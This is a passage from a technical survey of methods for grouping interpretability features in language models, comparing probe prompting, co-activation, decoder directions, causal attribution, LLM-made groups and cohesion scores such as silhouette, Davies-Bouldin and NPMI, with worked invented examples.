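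The search for a promoted word has weaknesses. In "capital of Texas", the written rule is to search backward from "of" and find "capital", but Birardi notes that the code searches forward, which would give "Texas". Names that span several tokens are another problem, because the pipeline keeps only the first token. A feature that promotes "New York" becomes "Say (New)", and so would one that promotes "New Mexico". The two could then end up in one group, because the pipeline merges features by role and name. The published comparison of the Dallas prompt with a similar one about Oakland includes a supernode called "United", presumably from "United States".

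Birardi also tried the English pipeline on a French prompt, "le contraire de 'petit' est" ("the opposite of 'small' is"). It produced no valid groups because the probes were in English and the list of function words had no French entries, so the pipeline couldn't match "est" to "is". Adding French probes and excluding more uninformative words improved the result, though it still needed manual corrections, and we can't tell how much each change helped. Birardi considers the pipeline unreliable for other languages unless the researcher adapts it, and expects computer code and mathematics to need their own lists too.

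The layer limits are specific to the model. Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers, so layer 7 is about a quarter of the way through. In a model with 12 layers, layer 7 would be past the middle, and the rule could miss earlier features that promote output. Birardi suggests adjusting the limit for shallower models.

Birardi chose the thresholds by hand, partly from the annotated printouts. The 2025 paper says this tuning used held-out examples, but its appendix says all tuning used circuits that were also in the evaluation. The groups may therefore look cleaner on those circuits than they would on new ones, even if small changes to the thresholds move few features.

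### How expected concepts enter the groups

The choice of concepts shapes the groups most. In the revision, researchers give the language model that writes the probes a list of the concepts they "expect to find". For the Dallas prompt, the list includes the two-step route through Texas that Lindsey and colleagues already described. If the model being studied also used a concept that nobody listed, no probe would elicit it, and its features would either go ungrouped or be labeled with a listed concept.

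The sentence form adds to this because every Dallas probe puts the expected concept after "is", where output-promoting features tend to peak. The search then names the feature after the nearest content word, so a Say-X feature that peaks there will almost always be named after an expected concept, whatever it promotes. Birardi recognises part of the problem, noting that a feature can appear consistent just because every probe contains "is", and proposes varying the sentences more. However, all five Dallas probes contain the word.

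The names of Relationship features come from an even narrower vocabulary, made up of words from the seed prompt and the names of concepts already found. For feature 12928 in layer 1, an automatic label based on a large body of text was "AssemblyCulture", while the pipeline's label was "(Texas) related". The pipeline chose "Texas" by a small margin, since the feature's total activation was 101 on "Texas" and 91 on both "Dallas" and "state". Within the individual probes, the feature peaked on "entity", "attribute" and "relationship", which are category words that the probe format had added. Birardi supports the Texas label with the feature's top-activating text, a Texas government document that mentions Austin. One document is weak support, and this one would fit a feature for official documents just as well.

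The researcher doesn't fully control which groups appear, because the activations are real measurements and an expected concept gets no group if no feature responds to it in the required way. Adding a few probes for concepts that should play no part in the answer, such as Ohio or basketball on the Dallas prompt, would show how easily the pipeline produces a convincing group where there should be none.

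## Do other ways of comparing features give the same groups?

Probe prompts group features by where they fire, as token lists do. Other methods compare features by whether they are active together, by their decoder directions, by their causes and effects inside the model, or by descriptions that a language model reads and sorts. If these methods produced the same groups as token overlap, the groups would be less likely to be an artifact of the method used. So far, the best evidence that the methods agree is for very broad groups, such as features for code and features for ordinary English.

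### Features that are active together

A token list shows which tokens activate a feature most, while co-activation measures whether two features are active at the same place in a text. Two features can be similar by one measure and not by the other. Suppose F1 fires on Texan place names in news reports and F2 fires on the same names in postal addresses. Their lists still have a Jaccard index of 0.67, but the features are never active together. Conversely, suppose one feature responds to the word "capital" and another to legal writing, with "pursuant" and "hereby" as its strongest tokens. Both could be active on "capital" in a statute, although they share no top tokens.

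Features that fire in the same place may fire on the same token, in the same passage or in the same document. Features for the words "Dallas" and "Texas" may rarely fire on the same token but often fire in the same passage. Using larger units therefore tends to give broader groups, closer to topics than to word meanings.

The choice of measure matters too. In this invented example, a corpus has 1,000 passages. A general feature is active in 100 of them, and a specific feature is active in 10 of those 100. Two unrelated features are each active in 10 passages, but never in the same one. Here nᵢ is the number of passages in which feature i is active, and nᵢⱼ is the number in which both i and j are active. *The Geometry of Concepts* compares these five measures:

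| Measure | Definition | General and specific | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index | nᵢⱼ / (nᵢ + nⱼ − nᵢⱼ) | 0.10 | 0 |
| Dice score | 2nᵢⱼ / (nᵢ + nⱼ) | 0.18 | 0 |
| Overlap coefficient | nᵢⱼ / min(nᵢ, nⱼ) | 1 | 0 |
| Simple matching | Share of passages where both are active or both inactive | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Phi coefficient | See below | 0.30 | −0.01 |

The phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables:

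φ = (n₁₁n₀₀ − n₁₀n₀₁) / √(nᵢ (N − nᵢ) nⱼ (N − nⱼ))

N is the number of passages, n₁₁ is the number where both features are active, n₀₀ is the number where neither is, and n₁₀ and n₀₁ are the numbers where only one is. Simple matching rates the unrelated pair above the related one because two rare features are both inactive in almost every passage. The Jaccard index underrates the related pair, giving it only 0.10 even though the specific feature is never active without the general one.

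### Families and clusters

Pairs of general and specific features are what O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, set out to find. They trained dictionaries on embeddings of about 272,000 astronomy abstracts and 153,000 computer science abstracts. Each abstract has a single embedding, so two features count as active together if both are active on the same abstract, and the method cannot tell which words activated them. The researchers kept only features whose labels predicted their activity well, then calculated:

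C(i, j) = nᵢⱼ / nᵢ

This is the share of feature i's abstracts on which j is also active. For the general and specific features above, the share is 1 when i is the specific feature and 0.1 when i is the general one. O'Neill and colleagues applied a threshold of 0.1 to these shares and built a maximum spanning tree, which connects the features through the strongest set of links that forms no loop. They pointed each link from the more frequent feature to the less frequent one. A feature family is a general parent and every feature reachable from it. To find smaller families, they removed the parents and repeated the process, for three rounds in total, and dropped near-duplicates.

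A maximum spanning tree uses the same links as single linkage, so families can have the chaining problem described earlier. But a family can only run from common features to rarer ones, which limits chaining because the family cannot pass through a rare feature to reach another common one.

The families typically had five to seven features, and 23% to 41% of features belonged to a family that met the researchers' standard for interpretability. The researchers expected child features to be active with their parent but rarely with each other. The astronomy results clearly fit this pattern, with parent–child co-activation about 7 to 12 times as high as co-activation between children. In computer science the ratio was only 1.2 to 3.5. It was lowest in the largest dictionary, where the supposed hierarchy is hard to distinguish from a group of features that are all active together.

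Where the pattern does hold, two children are in the same family only because they share a parent. If a parent feature responded to US states in general, and its children responded to Texas and Ohio, the children would seldom be active together. They might also share no top tokens, in which case grouping by token overlap would put them in different groups.

Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom used a much smaller unit, the single token, in GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B. They scored each pair of features by the Jaccard index of the token positions where each is active, linked the pairs that scored above a threshold, and raised the threshold until no connected cluster had more than 200 features. This is single linkage again, but the size limit sets the threshold, so the clusters need not meet a fixed standard of similarity. Many features have no links.

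One of their clusters, from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, fires on the token "of" in phrases about quantities. A hub feature is active in all of these phrases, with other features also active for "one of", "some of" or "all of". Phrases for intermediate quantities activate a mixture of these features. The "some of" feature is stronger than the "all of" feature in "many of" and weaker in "almost all of". Token overlap would probably group these features too, since they all fire on "of", but it could also include unrelated features that peak on the same word. Grouping by overlap would not show that the features combine to express a quantity.

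Another cluster, of five features in GPT-2 Small, fires inside social media web addresses and tracks how far a character is from the start of the last part of the address. These features fire mostly on tokens of one or two characters, so their token lists would not show their shared role.

Clusters of features that are active together depend on the size of the dictionary. Clarke and colleagues compared dictionaries of 768 to 49,152 features for the same layer of GPT-2 Small. As the dictionaries grew, features were active together less often and the clusters shrank. The researchers conclude that these clusters occur mainly in small dictionaries, whose features are coarse. Such a cluster therefore may not reflect a fixed division in the model.

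### Features with similar directions

A feature's decoder direction is part of the dictionary, so researchers can compare directions without running the model on any text. The usual measure is again cosine similarity, dᵢ · dⱼ / (‖dᵢ‖ ‖dⱼ‖), which is 1 if two features push the model's activations the same way and 0 if their directions are at right angles. Features with nearly the same direction add nearly the same thing to the activations, so there is little benefit to having both active on one token, and they can rarely be active together despite their similarity.

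A team tested whether directions alone give meaningful groups by using HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense regions of points and labels everything outside them as noise. It labeled more than 90% of the features as noise at every layer of Gemma-2-2B. A larger share of features clustered in GPT-2 Small, but only about 35% did even in its best layer.

Some of the remaining clusters made sense. One had 17 features for compass directions, including separate features for "northern", "southern" and "Western". Another had eight features for days of the week and the word "Yesterday". Token overlap would probably have missed both clusters, because their features respond to different words. A third cluster had five features for different uses of the word "side", which token overlap would probably have found as well. These are hand-picked examples from an informal write-up, so they show that comparing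 directions can find groups that token overlap misses, but they don't show how often this happens.

HDBSCAN can label a feature as noise even when it has one near neighbour, because the method needs several points close together to form a group. The team also tried k-means and a merging method like those described earlier, with mixed results.

In *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, Poupart (2024) clustered the features of Leela Chess Zero, a chess-playing network, by their activation patterns. This produced clusters and many outliers, but the clusters did not show up in the decoder directions. In two large clusters, the similarities between directions within a cluster bore no relation to those between clusters. The paper reports this result briefly and supports it mainly with plots. Poupart also trained the autoencoder in an unusual way, to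 separate what good and bad lines of play have in common from what distinguishes them, and this may have affected its decoder directions.

*The Geometry of Concepts* reports the most careful test of whether co-activation and direction give the same groups. The study used 50,000 documents run through Gemma-2-2B and a layer-12 dictionary of about 16,000 features. It counted two features as active together if both fired within the same block of 256 tokens. It then grouped the features by co-activation using spectral clustering, which treats similarities as the strengths of links in a network and divides the network where the links are weak. Finally, it grouped the features again by the cosine similarity of their directions.

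They compared the two groupings using adjusted mutual information, which measures how much a feature's group in one grouping reveals about its group in the other, after correcting for chance. They also trained a simple classifier to predict a feature's co-activation group from its direction, and tested it on the 20% of features held out from training. Both tests showed agreement, and the phi coefficient gave the closest match of the five measures. The mutual information was 954 standard deviations above the result for shuffled labels, and the classifier's accuracy was 74 standard deviations above the result for random directions.

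These figures rule out coincidence, but they don't measure how closely the groupings match. With 16,000 features, even weak agreement would be many standard deviations from chance. The groups the paper interprets are also very large. Dividing the features into two groups separates code and mathematics from English text, and dividing them into three roughly separates scientific papers from short messages and dialogue within the English text. Directions could match groups that large and still fail to distinguish Texas features from features for state capitals.

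### Features with similar causes and effects

*ADAG* compares the roles that features play in producing an answer, including causes and effects at distant tokens. It uses the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct instead of dictionary features, but the calculation would work for either.

For each prompt, every feature gets two lists of numbers. The input attributions estimate how much each earlier token contributed to the feature's activation:

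Attrₜ(f) = xₜ · ∂f/∂xₜ

Here xₜ is the vector for token t, and the derivative measures how sensitive the feature's activation f is to that vector. The output contributions estimate how much the feature raises or lowers the model's score for each candidate next token:

Contribⱼ(f) = f × ∂yⱼ/∂f

Here yⱼ is the score of candidate j before the model turns scores into probabilities. For two features on one prompt, let a be the cosine similarity of their input attributions and c the cosine similarity of their output contributions. Any negative value becomes zero, and the two are combined by their harmonic mean:

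s = 2ac / (a + c)

The harmonic mean is high only when both values are high. These invented values show what that does to the features from the earlier examples, including F6, which fires exactly like F4 but makes "Austin" less likely:

| Pair | Causes (a) | Effects (c) | Ordinary mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F4–F5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| F4–F6 | 0.9 | −0.8 | 0.05 | 0 |
| F1–F3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
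| F1–F4 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

F4 and F5, which were indistinguishable by their token lists, now share little, and F4 and F6 have nothing in common. With an ordinary mean, F1 and F3 would still have scored as fairly similar, only because their causes are similar.

The final similarity of two features is the average of s over the prompts where both appear in the attribution graph, or zero if there are none. An average can therefore rest on a single prompt. Spectral clustering then turns the table of similarities, S, into groups. It first adds up each feature's similarities to get Dᵢᵢ, places these totals on the diagonal of a matrix D, and computes:

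L = I − D^(−1/2) S D^(−1/2)

Here I is the identity matrix. If the features fell into k groups with no similarity between groups, L would have k eigenvalues equal to zero, and the matching eigenvectors would separate the groups exactly. Real groups are never this distinct, but the eigenvectors with the k smallest eigenvalues still tend to separate them. The method uses these eigenvectors as coordinates for the features and applies k-means. The researcher chooses k by hand, and the method assigns every feature to a group.

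With 64 groups, the results for a set of questions about state capitals resembled human analyses of the same circuit. On the question about Dallas, the model gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Switching off a group labelled "capital city first token" made "Texas" the top answer, at 93.4%. Switching off a group labelled "Dallas Texas" reduced "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%.

A drawback of this measure is that it can give high similarity scores to features in successive steps of the reasoning, since they often depend on the same words and support the same answer. The label "Dallas Texas" combines two steps that the human analysts kept apart. In the table, F1 and F4 score 0.75, which could put a Texas detector in the same group as a feature that promotes "Austin". Comparing token lists would keep those two features apart, since their lists share no tokens.

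### Groups made by a language model

*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* groups features using a language model's judgement instead of a similarity formula. GPT-5 mini writes a short description of each feature in a Gemma-2-2B attribution graph, based on five texts that activate the feature and the output tokens that it promotes and suppresses most. Using these descriptions, it first forms groups from the 50 most influential features, then assigns the rest in batches of 50, and finally merges equivalent groups, moves misplaced features and drops groups that seem irrelevant. It can leave features ungrouped. This costs about 5 cents for a graph of 40 to 80 features and about 60 cents for one of about 585.

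This procedure would probably handle F4 and F5 correctly. F4's description would mention that it promotes "Austin", and the instructions leave features for grammatical words such as "is" ungrouped. But the instructions build in a view of what counts as a concept, so if a model did use a verb of being as a meaningful step in its reasoning, the pipeline would tend to discard it. GPT-5 mini also receives the original prompt and the model's three most likely answers when it forms the groups. It can surely link Dallas to Texas without the descriptions, so it may readily form a Texas group, although the instructions require it to take group names from the descriptions.

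For 97 of 100 questions asking for the capital of the state or country that contains a given place, the pipeline found a group of features representing the unstated state or country. A manual check of the graphs for the other three found suitable features in two but not in the third.

The paper also compares the pipeline's groups with human ones on 15 graphs. In one test, a language model reads a summary of a group and picks the member from ten feature descriptions. In the other, it picks the five texts out of ten that activate features in the group. The figures below are for the pipeline limited to the 50 most influential features, which gives groups of roughly the same size as the human ones:

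| Grouping | Correct feature | Correct texts |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Random | 22.1% | 54.7% |

The pipeline has an advantage on the first test because it formed its groups from the same kind of descriptions that the test uses. On the text test, the two score about the same. The groups are therefore about equally easy to recognise, but a human and a language model could group a graph's features very differently and still get these scores.

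The pipeline ignores a feature's layer, its position in the prompt and its connections to other features. On arithmetic questions, its groups were too coarse to show the structure that researchers had already found.

### Testing the methods on the same circuits

*Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* compares several methods directly. Its own method starts from the places where a feature is most active, as token lists do, but represents each place by the model's internal state there instead of by the token. Each feature becomes a set of points, weighted by activation. The distance between two features is the lowest cost of moving one set onto the other:

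D(i, j) = min Σ πₚq cₚq

Here cₚq is the distance between point p of feature i and point q of feature j, and πₚq is the weight moved from p to q. The total weight moved from or to each point must equal that point's weight.

The difference from a token list is clearest in sums such as "5+3=". Many features fire on the "=" sign and would have identical top tokens, even though one of them might be active only when the first number is 5. In a blind comparison on such sums, volunteers preferred the matches based on internal states to those from the other methods.

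The main experiment divided circuits of 50 features into 5 groups and circuits of 200 into 20. A language model then wrote a caption for half of each group and tried to pick out the other half from a mixture. These are its success rates over 200 circuits:

| Basis for grouping | Gemma, 50 features | Gemma, 200 features | GPT-2, 50 features | GPT-2, 200 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest contexts | 60% | 64% | 69% | 74% |
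| Cosine of directions | 52% | 55% | 69% | 72% |
| Distance between directions | 55% | 62% | 56% | 72% |
| Language model | 58% | – | 65% | – |
| Influence on each other | 50% | 53% | 64% | 65% |

The language model has no score for the larger circuits because they were too long for it to process at once. In Gemma-2-2B, grouping by context was clearly better than grouping by the cosine of directions, but it was no better on the smaller circuits in GPT-2 Small. The low scores for influence are little evidence for or against ADAG's approach, because that baseline measures how strongly one feature affects another, while ADAG measures whether two features have similar causes and effects. Features can have similar causes and effects without affecting each other.

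Like the human comparison, this experiment tests how recognisable the groups are, not whether different methods produce the same groups. The captions also come from texts that activate the features, which favours methods that group by context. The paper reports that its groups for the Dallas circuit resembled a published set made by hand, but this comparison was by eye and covers only one circuit.

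### What agreement and disagreement imply

Agreement between two methods is most informative when they use different evidence. A language model that reads descriptions of a feature's strongest texts will often reproduce groups based on top tokens, because both methods start from the same activations. Getting the same groups from decoder directions would be more informative, because those directions come from the dictionary's weights. But the activations and the weights belong to one dictionary, so a peculiarity of its training could affect both. Repeating the comparison on a second dictionary would help rule this out, and is especially useful because Clarke and colleagues found that clusters change with dictionary size.

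When methods disagree, the way they disagree can help a researcher decide which features to group. Two features that share tokens and have similar directions but are never active together are probably narrow versions of one broader feature, so a researcher could merge them. The features for "northern" and "southern", for example, have similar directions but different tokens, which suggests that they belong to a category whose members the model has to distinguish. They could share a group in a catalogue of the dictionary, but they would have to be separate in a graph of how the model answers a question about which way to travel.

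## How is the cohesion of a group measured?

Cohesion is a score for a whole group or set of groups, while overlap compares two features at a time. Researchers measure cohesion with several formulas. Each compares the members in a single respect, so a group can score well on one measure and badly on another. The two groups that single linkage produces from the five invented features show this. {F1, F2, F3} covers Texas and state capitals. {F4, F5} is the mistaken group, whose members share function words but have different roles.

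### Shared tokens and shared peaks

The most direct score is the mean pairwise token overlap, the average Jaccard index over all pairs in a group G of n features:

O(G) = 2 / (n(n − 1)) × Σᵢ<ⱼ J(i, j)

The three pairs in the Texas group, {F1, F2, F3}, have overlaps of 0.67, 0.25 and 0.43, which average 0.45. The mistaken group, {F4, F5}, has only one pair, so its score is that pair's overlap, 0.43, and by this measure it is almost as cohesive as the Texas group.

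A high value means that two members typically share much of their token lists, but some pairs may share little. The Texas group's average of 0.45, for example, hides the weak overlap between F1 and F3. The score doesn't show whether the group is distinct, because the formula leaves out features outside the group. It also favours small groups. Removing the member with the lowest average overlap never lowers the mean, so a researcher can keep removing members until only the closest pair remains. Removing F3 raises the Texas group's score to 0.67.

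Agreement on the peak token is simpler still. It is the share of members whose peak is the group's most common (modal) peak:

A(G) = (members that peak on the modal token) / n

F1 and F2 activate most on "Texas" and F3 on "Austin", so {F1, F2, F3} scores 0.67. F4 and F5 both activate most on "is", so {F4, F5} scores 1.00, even though its features, unlike those in the first group, have different roles.

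The formula doesn't account for how common the peak token is. If 40% of the features in a graph peaked on "is", two features picked at random would both peak there 16% of the time, but they would be much less likely to both peak on "Sacramento" by chance. Group size also matters, since a pair can never score below 0.5.

### One feature across prompts, or several features together

Peak agreement is easy to confuse with peak consistency, one of the scores used in probe prompting. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (June 2026 version), Birardi and Paulo calculate peak consistency for one feature across several probes, so its value doesn't depend on which group the feature belongs to.

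The two measures can give opposite results. If three features peak on "Texas", "Dallas" and "Austin" respectively, each on the same word in every probe, their peak consistency is 1 but their agreement is only 0.33. If two features both peak on "is" in the first probe, "the" in the second and "as" in the third, their agreement is 1 but each has a peak consistency of only 0.33.

Birardi's 2025 version of the paper defines "peak-token consistency" for one feature across probes, but also uses the term for agreement within a group. Averaging the members' consistency scores can't show that agreement, because a group whose features each peak consistently on a different, unrelated word would also average 1.

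### Rising and falling together

Token lists and peaks discard most of the activation values. A researcher who wants to use them can record each feature's activation at the same T positions in a text and calculate the Pearson correlation for each pair:

r(i, j) = Σₜ (aᵢₜ − āᵢ)(aⱼₜ − āⱼ) / √( Σₜ (aᵢₜ − āᵢ)² × Σₜ (aⱼₜ − āⱼ)² )

Here aᵢₜ is the activation of feature i at position t, and āᵢ is its average over all positions. The group's score is the mean of r over all pairs. A value near 1 means the members' activations rise and fall together, and a value near 0 means they have no linear relationship.

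In the probe example, F4 had activations on "is" of 3, 20, 4, 2 and 2, while F5 had 11, 12, 11, 10 and 11. Their correlation is 0.82 even though F5 hardly changed, because correlation rescales each feature by its own variation and F5's small rise falls on the same probe as F4's large one. If F5's 12 had been 11, the correlation would have been 0.30. With so few positions, changing one activation by one unit can determine whether a group looks cohesive.

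Using more positions makes the score steadier, but positions where both features are silent can inflate it. Suppose each probe has ten tokens and both features fire only on that "is". The correlation over all fifty positions is 0.68, mostly because both features are silent in the same 45 places and active in the same five. F6, which fires exactly like F4 but makes "Austin" less likely, has a correlation of 1 with F4 however many positions the researcher uses, because the formula includes only activations, not effects on the output.

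### Comparing a group with its neighbours

The measures so far look only inside the group. The silhouette score also asks whether each feature would fit better somewhere else. For feature i, let a be its average distance to the other members of its group. Then take its average distance to the members of each other group, and let b be the smallest of these averages. The score is:

s(i) = (b − a) / max(a, b)

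A feature's silhouette score runs from −1 to 1. A high value means the feature is much closer to its own group than to any other, zero means it is equally close to its own group and the nearest other group, and a negative value means another group is closer.

With 1 − J as the distance, no token appears in both groups of the example, so b is 1 for every feature. The formula then reduces to 1 − a, which is the feature's average overlap with its own group. F1 scores 0.46, F2 0.55 and F3 0.34. The group means are therefore the same as the mean overlaps:

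| Measure | {F1, F2, F3} | {F4, F5} |
|---|---|---|
| Mean token overlap | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Mean silhouette | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Agreement on the peak token | 0.67 | 1.00 |

A silhouette score depends on the distance used to calculate it. *ADAG* uses the cosine similarity of features' causes and effects instead of their tokens, and by that measure F4 and F5 would score poorly if grouped together. A silhouette of 0.4 based on token lists therefore does not mean the same thing as one of 0.4 based on causes and effects.

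The Davies-Bouldin index works with group centres. Let Sₚ be the average distance of group p's members from their centre, and Mₚq the distance between the centres of groups p and q. For k groups:

DB = (1/k) Σₚ maxq≠ₚ (Sₚ + Sq) / Mₚq

Each group's score comes from comparing it with the neighbour it is hardest to separate from. Lower values are better because they mean that groups are compact and their centres are far apart. The index gives one number for the whole grouping, so it can hide a poor group among good ones. It also assumes that a group's centre summarises the group well, which is doubtful when the group is a chain of features or a general feature surrounded by specific ones.

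To apply it to the example, turn each token list into a row of ones and zeros, one entry per token, and use ordinary straight-line distance. The two groups give an index of 0.77. Moving F3 into a group of its own shows how far the two measures can diverge:

| Grouping | Mean silhouette (higher is better) | Davies-Bouldin (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| {F1, F2, F3}, {F4, F5} | 0.44 | 0.77 |
| {F1, F2}, {F3}, {F4, F5} | 0.37 | 0.50 |

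The silhouette score is better when F3 is grouped with the Texas features, but the Davies-Bouldin index is better when F3 is separate. Neither can establish whether F3 is a Texas feature, and their results differ largely because of how they are calculated for a group of one. A lone feature has a silhouette of 0 by convention, which lowers the average. In the Davies-Bouldin index, it has no spread, which counts as perfect compactness. Leaving F3 out of the silhouette average gives 0.46, which makes the separate grouping score better on the silhouette too.

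Disagreements like this also occur with real features. Birardi and Paulo clustered about 8,000 features by the numbers in their activation signatures, to see whether their four roles corresponded to natural groups. The silhouette for Ward linkage levelled off at eight groups, HDBSCAN found 13, and a statistical model that penalises extra groups scored best with ten. None of these methods produced four groups, and Birardi and Paulo describe their roles as a deliberate simplification of a finer structure.

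### Co-activation inside and between groups

Whether features are active together provides another comparison between a group and its surroundings. Average the co-activation of all pairs in the same group, then divide by the average for pairs in different groups:

R = mean of C(i, j) within groups / mean of C(i, j) between groups

A ratio of 1 means that sharing a group makes no difference. O'Neill and colleagues calculated this for their feature families, where C(i, j) is the share of feature i's abstracts on which j is also active. They call it the ratio of in-block to off-diagonal values, because a table of co-activations sorted by family has its within-family values in blocks along the diagonal. They also calculated a version that multiplies the two features' activation strengths on each abstract and adds up the products:

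| Abstracts | Features in the dictionary | Ratio from C | Ratio from strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astronomy | 3,072 | 5.13 | 5.47 |
| Astronomy | 6,144 | 4.72 | 5.87 |
| Astronomy | 9,216 | 2.00 | 3.05 |
| Computer science | 3,072 | 8.35 | 0.89 |
| Computer science | 6,144 | 7.33 | 1.07 |
| Computer science | 9,216 | 1.78 | 2.57 |

The first ratio is high partly because the researchers built the families from the strongest values of C. The strengths are a somewhat more independent check. They confirm the result for astronomy but not for the two smaller computer science dictionaries, where a ratio of 0.89 means that features in the same family were slightly less active together than features from different families. This may be because the sums of strengths, unlike C, are not divided by how often a feature fires, so features that fire often can have large values even when they are in different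 families.

A tight hierarchy can also have a modest ratio. In a family with one parent and five children, only five of the 15 pairs include the parent. In the extreme case, the children are never active together, so the other ten pairs have values of zero and lower the within-family average.

The unit of counting makes at least as much difference, even when the features and groups stay the same. Counting by token, if the five invented features fired only on their listed tokens, no Texas feature would fire on the same token as F4 or F5, so the between-group average would be zero and the ratio would have no finite value. If the count used whole passages instead, F5 would be active in almost all of them, since most passages contain "is" or "was", and the ratio could fall close to 1.

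### Checking the whole grouping

Average cohesion can look respectable even when one enormous group has absorbed most of the features and a few tiny groups hold the rest. *ADAG* checks for this with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the group sizes divided by their mean:

CV = σ / μ

The CV is 0 when all groups are the same size. The example's groups of three and two give 0.2. Dividing 64 features into groups of 61, 1, 1 and 1 gives 1.62, close to the maximum of 1.73 for four groups. The maximum rises with the number of groups and is about 7.9 for 64 groups. One clustering method in the *ADAG* experiments reached 7.12 with 64 groups, which implies that roughly 90% of the neurons were in a single group if the rest were spread evenly across the other groups.

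Balanced sizes make a graph easier to read, but there is no reason to expect a model's concepts to have equal numbers of features. A low CV rules out very uneven group sizes but doesn't show whether the right features are together, since randomly assigning features to equal groups would give a perfect score.

The other check is for features that work against each other. *ADAG* counts the share of within-group pairs whose contributions to the candidate outputs all have opposite signs:

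Opp = (within-group pairs with all signs opposed) / (all within-group pairs)

Mixing such features would make the group harder to steer, since strengthening all its members would push the output in opposite directions at once. This is the only measure so far that could detect the conflict between F4 and F6, and only if they had opposite effects on every candidate token. *ADAG* traces the model's five likeliest next tokens by default, so on one prompt a pair with opposite effects on "Austin" and three other tokens but the same effect on the fifth would not count as opposed. The check would also miss the mismatch between F4 and F5, because F5 does something other than oppose "Austin".

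### Asking a judge

All the formulas above measure a kind of similarity that the researcher chose beforehand. In a judgement test, a person or a language model makes that choice and has to tell the group's real members from substitutes.

In an intruder test, the judge sees several examples that belong together and one that doesn't, and tries to pick out the odd one. The test comes from topic modelling, where the examples are single words. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) adapts it to single features from a small language model, SmolLM2 135M. For each feature, the judge, a language model, reads four texts that activate it and one that activates other features but not this one. The researchers divided the activating texts into ten bands by activation strength, and a feature's score is the judge's accuracy averaged over the bands:

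I = (1/10) Σd (correct answers in band d / trials in band d)

Guessing would give a score of 0.20. The test doesn't require a written description of the feature, so a clumsy one can't lower the score. Reporting each band separately also reveals features that make sense only when strongly active.

The right pass mark is less obvious. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the same five-way test on features from Boltz-1, a model of biological molecules, with 24 to 54 trials per feature. It counts a feature as interpretable if the judge is right at least half the time. Under a weaker rule, which only requires the judge to beat chance at the 5% significance level, 61 of the 141 features tested passed. With the median of 42 trials, the judge needs to be right only about a third of the time for a feature to pass the weaker rule.

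To score a group instead of a feature, a researcher can take the four examples from different members and the intruder from a feature outside the group. The difficulty then depends on the intruder, since a text about cities in Oklahoma is harder to spot among texts about Texas than a text about football is. It also depends on whether the activating tokens are marked. If they are, {F4, F5} would probably pass, because the four examples would have "is" marked and the intruder would have a different token marked. Without the marks, F4's texts would look like passages about Texas and F5's like passages about anything, so the judge might well fail to find the intruder.

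In a decoy test, a judge sees two sets of texts, one from a single group and the other assembled from many groups, and has to say which is the real group. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. One researcher tried this with clusters of activations from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. Each real set had 20 texts from one cluster, and each decoy had one text from each of 20 other clusters. Over 500 trials, a language model acting as the judge chose correctly about 97% of the time. For single features from a sparse autoencoder, it was right about 79% of the time.

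This is not evidence that groups of features are more coherent than single features, because the clusters contained no features. They were groups of activations, meaning token positions at which the model was in a similar state. The comparison was also uneven. The researcher estimated that the 20 texts for a cluster were the best of about 161,000 candidates, while the 20 for a feature were the best of about 39. The feature sets would therefore have included many weak activations, which are often hard to interpret.

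Another weakness of the 97% result is that accuracy was already nearly perfect with only 64 clusters, including one for nouns and one for verbs, and rose only slightly as the clusters became finer. The test is useful for detecting incoherent groups, but it can't distinguish a precise concept from a word class. {F4, F5} would very likely pass it too.

### Coherence scores from topic modelling

Topic models sort documents by subject and describe each topic with a list of words. Researchers in that field have long scored those lists by whether the words tend to appear together. The usual measure for a pair is normalised pointwise mutual information:

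NPMI(u, v) = log[ p(u, v) / (p(u) p(v)) ] / −log p(u, v)

Here p(u) is the share of documents that contain word u, and p(u, v) is the share that contain both u and v. NPMI is 1 if the words appear only together, 0 if they are independent and −1 if they never appear together. If "Texas" appears in 40 of 1,000 documents, "Austin" in 20 and both in 15, their NPMI is 0.70.

*Model Directions, Not Words* (2025), which builds topic models from sparse-autoencoder features, averages this score over the 45 pairs among each topic's ten top words. The score applies to the words that describe a topic, not to the features behind it, so using it on a group of features would require pooling their token lists first. Unlike token overlap, the score could be high for a group whose features share no tokens, such as features for different days of the week, if the words often occur in the same texts.

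NPMI also treats function words differently from every other measure here. If "is" appears in 600 of the 1,000 documents, "was" in 500 and both in 320, their NPMI is only 0.06, because words that common often appear together by chance. {F4, F5} would therefore score close to zero, well below the Texas group. A flawless group of features for verbs of being would score just as low, so the low score reflects how common the words are, not the mismatch between F4 and F5.

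Rare words can score too high. Two words that each appear once in the corpus, in the same document, get the maximum score of 1. *Multi-scale Hybridized Topic Modeling* (2022) reports a topic described by "seven", "jaguars" and "mitts" that scored about 0.65, although the words have no visible connection. A larger corpus would help. *A Survey on Neural Topic Models* (2024) recommends a large external corpus for this kind of score, but *Model Directions, Not Words* used its own training texts.

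A variant called C_V compares each word's whole pattern of associations with that of the list. For a list of T words, let v(xᵢ) be the row of NPMI values between word xᵢ and every word on the list, and let V be the sum of these rows:

C_V = (1/T) Σᵢ cos(v(xᵢ), V)

A high value means that the words have similar associations across the list. According to the survey, coherence scores can agree with people's ratings of topics, and C_V does better than earlier measures. *vMF Sentence LDA* (2026), however, describes automated coherence scores as imperfect proxies for human judgement, and therefore repeats its main comparison with a second score.

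## Does a high cohesion score show that a grouping is right?

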